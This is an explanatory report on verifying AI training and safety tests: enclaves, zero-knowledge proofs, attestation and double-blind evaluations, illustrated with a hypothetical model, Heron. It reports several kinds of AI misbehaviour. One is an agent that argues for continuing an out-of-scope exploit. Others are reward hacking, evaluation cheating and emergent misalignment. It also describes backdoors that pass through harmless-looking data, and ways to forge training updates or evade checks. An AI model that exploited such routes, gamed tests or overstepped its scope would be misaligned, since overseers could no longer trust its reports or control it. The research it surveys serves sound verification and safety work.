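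Asad and Grunseid's timings suggest that this is practical on a single server. For a run across 2,500 servers, the programs would also have to verify each other's identity and record what they exchanged.

Many older GPUs, including the A100, have no enclave, so Ge and colleagues use one on the CPU to supervise an untrusted GPU. Their goal is to certify differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that no one person's data has much influence on the model. Training language models entirely on the CPU took eight to nine times as long, so in their design the GPU calculates the gradients. The enclave keeps the official copy of the weights, adds the noise, and recomputes a random sample of the GPU's results.

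This reduces the slowdown to between 4.4% and 14.9%, but it brings back the sampling problem. Ge and colleagues found that a company gained little or nothing from forging fewer than 50 updates, which was under 1% of each language-model run, so they designed the checks to catch more frequent cheating. They tested companies that wanted a more accurate model than the privacy rules allowed, and they say other attacks might work differently. Someone with a different aim, such as planting one dangerous habit in Heron, might need only 50 updates.

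Either kind of enclave also has the weaknesses already described when the machine's owner is the one under suspicion.

### Proving every step with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. It is a cryptographic proof that someone did a computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a version for training, in which the trainer proves that it correctly trained a model on a dataset without revealing either. A commitment fixes both in advance. It works like a hash but also lets the trainer prove facts about the hidden contents.

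The trainer rewrites each update as a large set of equations between whole numbers, then commits to every number involved, including intermediate results. The verifier sends random challenges. A trainer who broke even one equation would have a negligible chance of answering them all correctly. The challenges are short even when the computation is very large. A common technique called sumcheck checks a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms remaining.

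Whole-number arithmetic has no rounding differences, so the verifier can require an exact match. The proof covers every update, which removes the need to check a sample. The guarantee would also hold even if the owner had taken the chip apart and copied its key. For this method, hardware matters only because faster chips could produce the proof sooner.

Speed is the main obstacle. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each update of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network.

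Recent systems handle much larger models, but only for low-rank adaptation, a light form of fine-tuning. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that the VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, claim 17 to 31 seconds, but Xia and colleagues list the model size for that result as not reported, so the two results are hard to compare.

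Xia and colleagues give several reasons for the delay. AI chips are fast at multiplying 8- or 16-bit numbers, but many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so it has to work through the model one layer at a time to fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Specialised chips could speed up parts of this work, but only three of the 20 accelerator designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed had been tested on machine learning, all three with an older type of image network.

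If proving all of Heron's training took 1,000 times as long as the training, Larkfield's cluster would need about 268 years. To finish the proof in another 98 days, Larkfield would need 20 million chips. The proof would probably take even longer than this estimate, because every weight can change at every update in full training. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged, so the prover can commit to them once and reuse the commitment.

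Fine-tuning is more promising. At 249 seconds a step, one GPU could prove 1,000 steps in under three days. A developer could therefore prove that it had put a 13-billion-weight model through a declared course of safety fine-tuning. FLOP counters tend to miss small but important runs like this.

A proof would not keep everything secret, either. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public method for checking the proof effectively reveals the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

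*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, states the most optimistic position in its title. According to its abstract, rules about training currently depend on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify it. Liu and Sharma describe the paper as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware, so "possible" refers to a system engineers might build rather than one Larkfield could use now.

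Liang and colleagues' method proves how well a finished model scores on questions that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. It does not show how the model was made, so it avoids most of the computation that a proof of training would need. The computation it does need does not depend on how long the training took.

| Method | Largest model shown | Extra cost | What the verifier must trust |
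|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of committed segments (SciCheck) | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining | That the trainer could not predict which segments would be drawn |
| Transcripts with snapshots logged by chips (Shavit) | None, as it is only a design | Not measured | The firmware, the chips' keys and the list of chips |
| Replay with a tolerance (OVIG) | Models from the Qwen3 family, fine-tuning only | 14.3% more computation, besides setting the limit | Most of the committee, and whoever set the limit |
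| Continuous records with 1% of updates replayed (Training Witnesses) | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A signing program on the trainer's machine |
| Training inside a GPU enclave | About 43 billion weights, in timed steps only | 11–24% more time per step | The chip makers, and that nobody has tampered with the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion weights, light fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times the duration of each step | Cryptographic assumptions and the code that produces and checks the proof |

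### Proving that no other training took place

Attestation can show that a particular server is still running the recorded model. It is much harder to show that Larkfield did no other training anywhere, because a chip can report only on its own computations.

Hidden runs matter even if Larkfield releases only the recorded model. Larkfield might train 50 versions of Heron from different random seeds and keep the one that recommends the company's painkiller most often. The record of that run would be accurate, but it would omit the other 49 runs and the reason for the choice. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in SciCheck, which does not verify how a scientist arrived at the training plan.

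To prove that a run did not happen, Larkfield would have to account for everything its chips did. Shavit's plan relies on such an account. Inspectors would treat any snapshot without a matching transcript as a sign of undeclared training, and countries that make chips would track each one so that nobody could assemble a secret cluster. But by 2023 companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features, and Shavit concedes that governments might not be able to find some of them. Because developers could use these chips or ordinary processors, the plan cannot detect training runs below a certain size.

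That minimum could easily be too high to cover fine-tuning, which might need no more than the 20 chips in the inspection example. If those chips were undeclared, even a perfect account of the 20,000 chips in Oregon would not show their work.

Other proposals aim to rule out large training runs without reading every record. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* starts from a difference between training a model and using one. Chips that train one model must keep combining their results, but chips that answer different users' questions have little need to share data. A data centre that could prove its work stayed in separate compartments would show that it was not training a frontier model, while keeping its customers' data confidential.

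Governments could also make secret training impractical instead of trying to detect it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum essay, suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, before anyone could copy out the new weights. It also suggests recomputing the chips' outputs, which would leave almost no room to smuggle data out. The essay's guess is that either measure would probably defeat current training methods, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it. This is plausible for large training runs, but nobody has tested these measures against a determined developer.

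*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more positive about treaties. It concludes that even on pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. This fits the arithmetic for agreements about frontier-scale training, which is hard to hide. An agreement not to fine-tune models to behave badly would be far harder to verify.

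### What a perfect record would establish

If all these problems were solved and the regulator held a complete and accurate record of Heron's training, it would know which code ran, which data Heron was trained on and in what order, and that nothing else had affected the weights. It could confirm that Larkfield had carried out the safety fine-tuning it promised. It could also search the dataset for banned papers and settle any accusation that Larkfield had used stolen patient records.

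The regulator would still have to judge the data and code for itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a certificate of this kind can show that an output came from running a program on an input, and that the input came from a particular source, but not that the source was correct. If a medical website in the dataset gave the wrong dose for a drug, the record would include the mistake. No one could read the whole dataset to look for such errors. If Heron trained on 16 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 90,000 years. Even someone who understood the data perfectly could not tell from it what Larkfield intended or which goals Heron acquired.

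A record would be most useful once somebody had a specific suspicion. If Heron told patients to take too much of a drug, investigators could find every training document that mentioned the drug, return to a checkpoint from before Heron was trained on them, and repeat the training without them. If the dangerous advice disappeared, the documents would be the likely cause. The experiment would take little computing if the documents came from the final fine-tuning, but if they appeared in the first week of training, it would take Larkfield's whole cluster about three months.

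## Training intent: why a verified record does not show purpose

Heron's fourth certificate states that Larkfield made Heron to inform patients, and that Heron pursues that aim and no other. Suppose the regulator has a complete and accurate record of Heron's training. Whether the record supports the certificate depends on which of three meanings of "intent" is used.

The developer's purpose is why Larkfield's managers trained Heron, such as to help patients or to sell painkillers. The written objective is the number that the training code is designed to raise or lower. The acquired goals are the aims Heron tends to pursue after training, including in situations that never came up in training. Larkfield could mean well, write an objective that captures its purpose badly, and end up with a model whose goals match neither the purpose nor the objective.

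### Two laboratories, one record

Two hypothetical laboratories, Alder and Birch, each train a model to predict how tightly a protein will bind to human cells. Alder wants to design a vaccine and Birch a weapon. They use the same public dataset, code and random seed on the same kind of chip, and their software makes every calculation exactly repeatable. The two jobs are therefore identical byte for byte, and their final weights have the same hash.

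Every attestation would be true of both laboratories. The hashes of the code, data and weights would match, and so would the FLOP counts. The chips' serial numbers and signatures would differ, but these only identify the machines.

Better chips would not help. An inspector who judges from the record alone is applying some rule that turns a record into a verdict:

verdict = rule(record)

If Alder and Birch have the same record, the rule must either clear both laboratories or accuse both, so it will be wrong about one of them. This is true whether the rule is a simple program or the judgement of the world's best biologist.

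In less contrived cases, a record can still be evidence of purpose. If Birch had used a dataset that only a weapons maker would need, the inspector would have good reason to investigate. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely weapons makers are than vaccine makers to run the job. Suppose one in 1,000 laboratories that train such models wants a weapon. If both kinds of laboratory are equally likely to run the job, finding that a laboratory ran it leaves the chance that it wants a weapon at one in 1,000. If weapons makers are 50 times as likely to run it, the chance rises to about 5%, which might justify a visit but not a conviction.

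A developer's purpose also doesn't determine whether the work is dangerous. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, imagines a drug company that uses AI to improve a protein's binding for a treatment. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. The company's purpose has not changed, but its work could now help someone cause harm.

Großmann adds that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed. Anyone who decides what was intended only after seeing the result can call almost any harm unintended. This would be a practical problem under the AI Kill Switch Act, which defines a loss of control partly by what the developer or operator intended. Officials would need to know what Larkfield had intended before the accident, and the training record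 would not contain that.

### What the written objective leaves out

The written objective is much easier to check, because it is part of the code. In the main stage of training a language model, it is usually to minimise a loss, which for each word (strictly, each token) is:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

If Heron gave the right word a probability of 0.5, the loss for that word is 0.69, and if it gave 0.9, the loss is 0.11. An inspector can find the formula for this loss in the code and replay parts of the run to confirm that the chips used it.

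But Larkfield wants Heron to inform patients, and nobody knows how to write that as a formula. Suppose Larkfield instead pays people to rate Heron's answers from 1 to 5, then trains Heron to get high ratings. A patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, and they are not. Raters who know little about drugs give "Yes, that's fine" an average of 4.6 and "Ask your pharmacist before you take them" an average of 3.9. Training will push Heron towards the reassuring answer, and the record will correctly show that the code did what Larkfield wrote.

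Großmann cites two results about such substitutes, or proxies. Skalse and others proved that optimising a proxy can produce less of what the developer wants unless strong conditions hold. Gao and others found in experiments that optimising a proxy harder first improved performance by the true standard and then made it worse. A record showing that Larkfield trained Heron thoroughly on its objective could therefore be a sign that Heron performs worse by the true standard.

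A model can also accurately describe what its developer wants and then do something else. Großmann recounts how METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then argued for continuing because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

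Exploiting a flaw in the training objective is called reward hacking, and it may affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models became more misaligned on other tests at about the time they learned to reward hack, while models that never learned it did not. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, models that hacked scored about as well on those tests as models that never had. To judge how an objective will affect a model, an inspector would therefore need to know whether the model will find a flaw in it and how the prompts describe exploiting that flaw.

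Even a sound objective can fit more than one goal. Suppose every training question about doses concerns a healthy adult. A model that gives the safe dose for the patient and a model that gives the dose printed on the packet will then produce the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers will differ only when someone with failing kidneys asks. If a model performs competently in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

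### Emergent misalignment

Unlike Larkfield's purpose, any goals Heron has acquired must be encoded somehow in the record, because the record includes the finished weights. These weights determine how Heron responds to any input, apart from some random choices between words. But nobody has a reliable way to read goals from weights, and recent experiments show that training data can affect a model in ways the data's contents do not suggest.

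Betley and others published the best-known example in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

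*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that 6,000 examples were enough to make models give misaligned answers. The models did so 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The 6% is probably the fairer estimate, because the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards to showcase interesting behaviour.

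In a control experiment, Betley and others kept the assistant's insecure code exactly the same but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models fine-tuned on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers' explanation was that supplying insecure code to a teacher who asked for it does not imply malice.

A complete training record would contain the users' messages, so an inspector could see which version a developer had used. But a program that searched only the assistant's answers for insecure code would give the same result for both versions. Before Betley and others ran the experiment, even an inspector who read both datasets in full would have had little reason to expect that one would make a model praise Nazis.

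Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the control was less reassuring than it had seemed. They tested models both with the usual questions and with prompts that resembled the training data. For models trained on the teaching version, they placed each question inside a note about preparing materials for a class. For the other models whose training data included insecure code, they asked for the answer as a piece of Python text.

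| Model and training data | Misaligned answers to the usual questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near zero | Near zero |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

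The teaching version had a much weaker effect on GPT-4o, at 0.3%. So the same data can affect two models from the same company differently.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, ran the largest replication, which covered GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and on secure code, and counted it as misaligned only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so with both random seeds tested. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. A Llama model with 70 billion weights became significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other.

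The amount of training mattered too. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 updates and was not yet significantly misaligned, but it was significantly misaligned by the end. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Developers can save intermediate versions and test them, but this finding is less useful to an inspector judging a run from its code and data, because the result depended on the model's size, the random seed and when training stopped.

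*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in all four models fine-tuned on insecure code. Model size may explain the apparent conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's two out of 12. Of the four models, the two open ones had 235 billion and 397 billion weights, both above the level at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects.

Nadaf offers a partial explanation, based on an open model with 14 billion weights. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Before any fine-tuning, telling the model that a speaker was reckless shifted its activations in a similar direction whether the subject was code or sport. Training on bad behaviour in one subject may push the model in this shared direction, which would affect its answers on every subject. When Nadaf blocked the direction throughout training, the rate of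 misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the behaviour it was being trained on. Adding the direction to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

But Nadaf's own models did not reproduce the original control result. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. The broad effect is well established in some large models, but it is less certain how much the stated reason for the insecure code matters.

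### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and others described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that looks harmless, so an inspector would not get the warning that insecure code gives. The researchers told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, although the data contained nothing about animals.

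Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how this can happen:

1. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant amount, called a steering vector.
2. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes.
3. Training the student to reproduce those numbers gives it a similar shift.
4. When someone asks the student about animals, the shift makes "owl" a more likely answer.

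To test this, Blank and colleagues kept the instruction but removed the vector from the teacher's activations. Students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which may also explain why the effect usually requires a teacher and student built from the same model. But preferences for some animals, such as giraffes and frogs, did not transfer at all, and the effect appeared only with low-rank fine-tuning, the light method described earlier.

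Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheated whenever it played chess against a computer it could not beat fairly. They trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences, along with the probabilities it had given to possible next tokens. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from a normal teacher, or from teachers with random steering vectors, cheated in at most 7.3%.

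A backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, also passed from the teacher to the student. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on numbers alone, the student did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names.

An inspector who knew which trait the teacher had would still not know what the student learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher told to like emerald could make the student's probability of answering "green" rise more than its probability of answering "emerald".

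The trait can even pass through the written objective. Many developers now have one model score another's answers, and train the model being scored to earn higher scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write invented words or numbers and had a judge model with a favourite animal score them. The students' preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small. In one example given for scale, the relative likelihood of two animals' names changed by about 7%. Still, an inspector who read "maximise the judge's score" in Heron's training code would also need to know what hidden traits the judge had.

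Suppose Larkfield buys dosage calculations from a supplier. The supplier generated them with another copy of Heron's base model, after telling it to favour a certain painkiller. The calculations might all be correct and never mention the painkiller. Heron's record would contain the calculations but not the supplier's instruction. If Larkfield had generated the calculations itself as part of the recorded run, the inspector could find the instruction in the record.

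Most of these experiments used small open models and simple traits, and some attempts to pass on a trait failed. The experiments show that training data can carry a trait that no one reading the data would notice, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

### The argument in full

The case against treating a training record as proof of intent has five premises:

1. A perfect record establishes which code, data and starting weights produced the final weights. It does not establish why anyone wanted them.
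2. Two developers with different purposes can produce the same record.
3. Any method that uses only the record has to reach the same verdict about both developers.
4. The record contains the written objective, but the objective may capture the developer's wishes badly, and models with different goals can score equally well on it.
5. The final weights determine whatever goals the model has, but nobody can reliably infer those goals from the weights or predict them from the code and data.

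A verified record therefore does not, by itself, establish intent in any of the three senses. Better hardware cannot change the conclusion about the developer's purpose, because it is a matter of logic. Further research could overturn the conclusion about the model's goals, which depends on the state of research in 2026. Each of the four replies below either relies on something besides the record or uses the record to answer a different question.

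### Regulating acts instead of purposes

A regulator could drop the question of purpose and ban certain kinds of training outright, just as a speed limit applies to every driver, whatever the reason for hurrying. Chips are much better suited to checking such rules than rules about purpose. The ban would treat Alder and Birch alike, and the regulator would accept this drawback to have a rule it could enforce.

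*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) is a good test of this idea. It examines how governments could verify an international ban on research that would advance frontier AI, and it lists 28 possible mechanisms. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment.

Some of the rules it considers are about acts. For example, an agreement might allow at most 5% of a model's training data to consist of computer code, to keep the model from becoming good at AI research. If Heron trained on 16 trillion tokens, the limit would be 800 billion tokens of code. A program could count the code tokens in a verified dataset, though there would be some disagreement over what qualifies as code.

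But the paper leaves open which research governments should ban. Scher describes restricted research as work that is prohibited because, for instance, it contributes to AI capabilities or threatens the verification system. These criteria depend on the later effects of research, which Scher says are inherently difficult to predict. The organisations that most need watching are also hard to judge, because their permitted work resembles prohibited work.

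A regulator could avoid predicting effects by banning every experiment above a certain size, but the limit would have to be very low. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. That is less than a sixty-thousandth of the computation used to train Heron. A limit that low would cover much harmless work, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small worldwide.

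Hardware checks are probably still best used to regulate specific acts. This works well when the act itself is the concern, as with a cap on computation. For alignment, though, the regulator cares about how the model turns out, so it would have to find acts that reliably produce an aligned model.

### An agreed review program inside an enclave

Larkfield and the regulator could instead agree on a program that would review Heron's code and data inside a secure enclave. The program would read everything but release only its verdict, so Larkfield would not have to show its trade secrets or its patients' records to an inspector. An attestation would confirm that the agreed program had run on the files whose hashes appear in Heron's training record.

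Scher proposes a similar review but does not specify an enclave. An AI system would read all the code at organisations capable of frontier research and report only findings relevant to the ban, such as the use of a novel training algorithm. Scher says it would be difficult for inspectors to verify that the right review happened every time and to ensure that the reviewing AI was competent, was not sabotaging the process and could not be tricked.

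An enclave could largely solve the first problem for work on monitored chips, provided it was secure against Larkfield. It would do little about the second, because a signed report that a gullible reviewer had approved Heron's code would prove only that the approval took place.

A good reviewer could nevertheless find things that people would miss. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for the hidden instruction behind a dataset. It first finds numbers that, when given to the original model in place of an instruction, make the dataset as predictable as possible. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In tests on number sequences from teacher models with a preference for one of four animals, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts.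 Of the eight existing methods, one succeeded seven times and the others never did.

SALVE also worked when Hu and colleagues mixed the suspicious numbers with unrelated data, as long as the mixture still affected the student. It was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a written instruction. The results are promising for a review program. However, a preference for cats is much simpler than a plan to deceive users, and someone who knew the regulator used SALVE might design data to evade it.

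It is harder to predict what a dataset will do to a particular model. Nadaf tried to predict this from the first training update. In 69% of the groups of questions tested, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than the same code did when it was requested for teaching. But the models' answers after training did not follow that pattern. A review program that relied on this measurement would have ranked the two datasets in the wrong order.

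And no review program, however good, could distinguish Alder from Birch, whose files are the same.

### Evidence from people and documents

Investigators usually establish a person's purpose from what that person said, wrote and did. Birch's managers would have ordered different equipment, hired different specialists and written different e-mails than Alder's managers. This evidence lies outside the training record, so it can distinguish the two laboratories. Interviews and whistleblowers, among the six layers of verification described earlier, can also provide it.

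Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. A whistleblower programme could follow the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Under another proposal, five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. Scher considers these statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

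Hardware and cryptography could strengthen some of this evidence. Scher suggests that organisations register their research plans in advance. If Larkfield filed a statement of Heron's purpose before training began, and the regulator kept its hash, Larkfield could not rewrite the statement after an accident. This would also meet Großmann's demand that people judge alignment against a target they fixed beforehand. The statement could still be a lie, but investigators could compare it with the company's later conduct.

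Evidence from people is much less useful for identifying a model's acquired goals. If Larkfield's engineers had unknowingly bought the supplier's dosage calculations, they could all truthfully swear that they had never trained Heron to favour a painkiller. A whistleblower could not reveal the problem, because nobody at the company would know about it.

### Reading goals from the weights

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent. If it became reliable enough, an inspector could look for Heron's goals in its weights without relying on the dataset or Larkfield's staff. This would challenge the premise that nobody can infer a model's goals from its weights.

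Researchers have made some progress in detecting simple traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with directions that correspond to words in the original model. It can identify a trait the student model acquired, and it needs neither the training data nor a separately trained interpreter. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Fierro and Roger in which a similar comparison detected emergent misalignment during training, but only in models of up to 7 billion weights.

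Finding a concept in the weights is easier than identifying a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that in most studies the teacher likes the thing in question, so the results cannot show whether the student acquired the liking or only the concept. Kim and Choi found that a judge told to hate an animal largely kept the preference for larger or smaller numbers that it had when told to love the animal. An inspector who found a strong trace of a painkiller's name in Heron's weights would therefore not know whether Heron was inclined to recommend the drug or to warn patients against it.

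Finding a harmful direction also does not mean that someone can remove it. Nadaf edited the weights of misaligned models in three ways after training, and the misalignment persisted each time. In one case, it returned almost entirely within the part of the model that Nadaf had cleared.

Goldwasser, Kim and others proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can deliberately give a model certain behaviours that no efficient test can detect. A model might therefore contain a backdoor even if an inspector finds nothing.

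An imperfect tool could still be valuable against goals that nobody had tried to hide. Suppose 10% of models like Heron have a harmful goal, and a tool detects it 90% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the tool finds nothing in Heron, the chance that Heron has such a goal falls from 10% to about 1%. A chip could attest that the tool had run on weights 7c1e…04 and found nothing. But calculating the 1% requires first measuring how often the tool misses real goals, and most of the studies above tested their methods on traits that the researchers had planted and knew to look for.

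## Attested safety tests: what they establish about behaviour

A regulator who cannot read Heron's goals from its weights can still test Heron by asking it questions and grading the answers. Heron's fifth certificate reports one such test, in which Heron gave dangerous advice on 3 of 10,000 questions.

If Larkfield runs the test, outsiders have to trust the result, but they would find it difficult to run the test themselves. If an auditor sends the questions over the internet, Larkfield sees them and could train Heron on them. The auditor could run the test on its own computers, but then Larkfield would have to hand over Heron's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that current methods protect the auditor's secrets especially poorly.

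### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a secure enclave, so that neither side has to show the other anything. For Heron it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test, which consists of questions and a program that asks them and marks the answers.
2. An enclave starts from a software image that anyone can inspect. It creates a new pair of keys and signs a report containing the image's hash and the public key.
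3. Larkfield and the auditor each check this report. Larkfield then encrypts Heron's weights so that only this enclave can open them, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
5. The test program outputs one overall result. The enclave signs a statement tying the result to the hashes of the weights and the test, publishes it in a public log and shuts down.

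Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had ordinary processors but no GPU. They therefore used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and quantised it, storing each weight less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 16. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), articles to summarise (XSum) and user messages that might provoke a toxic reply (ToxicChat).

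| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Ordinary processor, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio matches the ordinary processor's $2.61. The enclave's $5.80 is about 48 times the GPU's price. Even so, if Heron were this size and gave 200-token answers, a test of 10,000 questions would cost only $116. The bigger problem is that the test would take nearly 13 days, compared with less than three hours on the GPU.

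Enclaves that include a GPU remove most of this delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that an H100 in confidential mode handled 11.5% to 20.2% less work when many users sent requests at once. Asad and Grunseid measured smaller losses on well-configured Blackwell chips.

The protocol also lets a developer test a quantised copy and serve the full model. An enclave quantises the model and signs a statement that the copy came from the original. This establishes the copy's origin but not that the two models behave alike. The gap between 51.4% and 58.9% is a reason for some caution about assuming that they do, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

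### Testing a commercial model

In August 2026 Google announced a larger trial. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam whose questions the student has not seen. The technical paper, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an H100 enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, an independent research institute, supplied prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts.

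Both tests used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined that runs code in the enclave only after both sides approve it. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. An earlier trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins.

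The Google trial was an advance because it protected real secrets on both sides, but its guarantees were weaker than the design calls for. Ideally, each side reads the other's code, and software confirms that any hidden passages call only functions that cannot send data out. Google found it too much work to rewrite its model to fit this rule, so AVERI accepted that some code would go uninspected. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

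Google provided the cloud and owned the model under test, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The paper gives no test scores, and its estimate of under 5% overhead comes from Nvidia, not from its own measurements.

In the earlier trial, people took more time than the computers did. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on and running one small test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, of which the computers needed 71 seconds.

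### The certified sentence

If everything works, the enclave's signature supports only the claim that a model with a particular hash got a particular score on a test with a particular hash. For Heron, the claim is that weights 7c1e…04 gave 10,000 answers, and the marking program in test 3ac8… counted 3 of them as dangerous.

The marking program, not a doctor, counts the dangerous answers, so the result depends on how well the program recognises them. In the prototype, a small language model classified 12 of 500 answers as toxic, which gave the certified figure of 2.4%. If Heron's marking program recognised only half of all dangerous answers, the certificate would still accurately report the program's count, but the true number would be closer to 6.

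A model can also earn points in ways the test's designers did not intend. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this evaluation cheating. In one of its examples, models had to exploit a particular flaw in a server as part of a security test, but some crashed the server by flooding it with traffic instead. An enclave would sign a score that counted this as a success.

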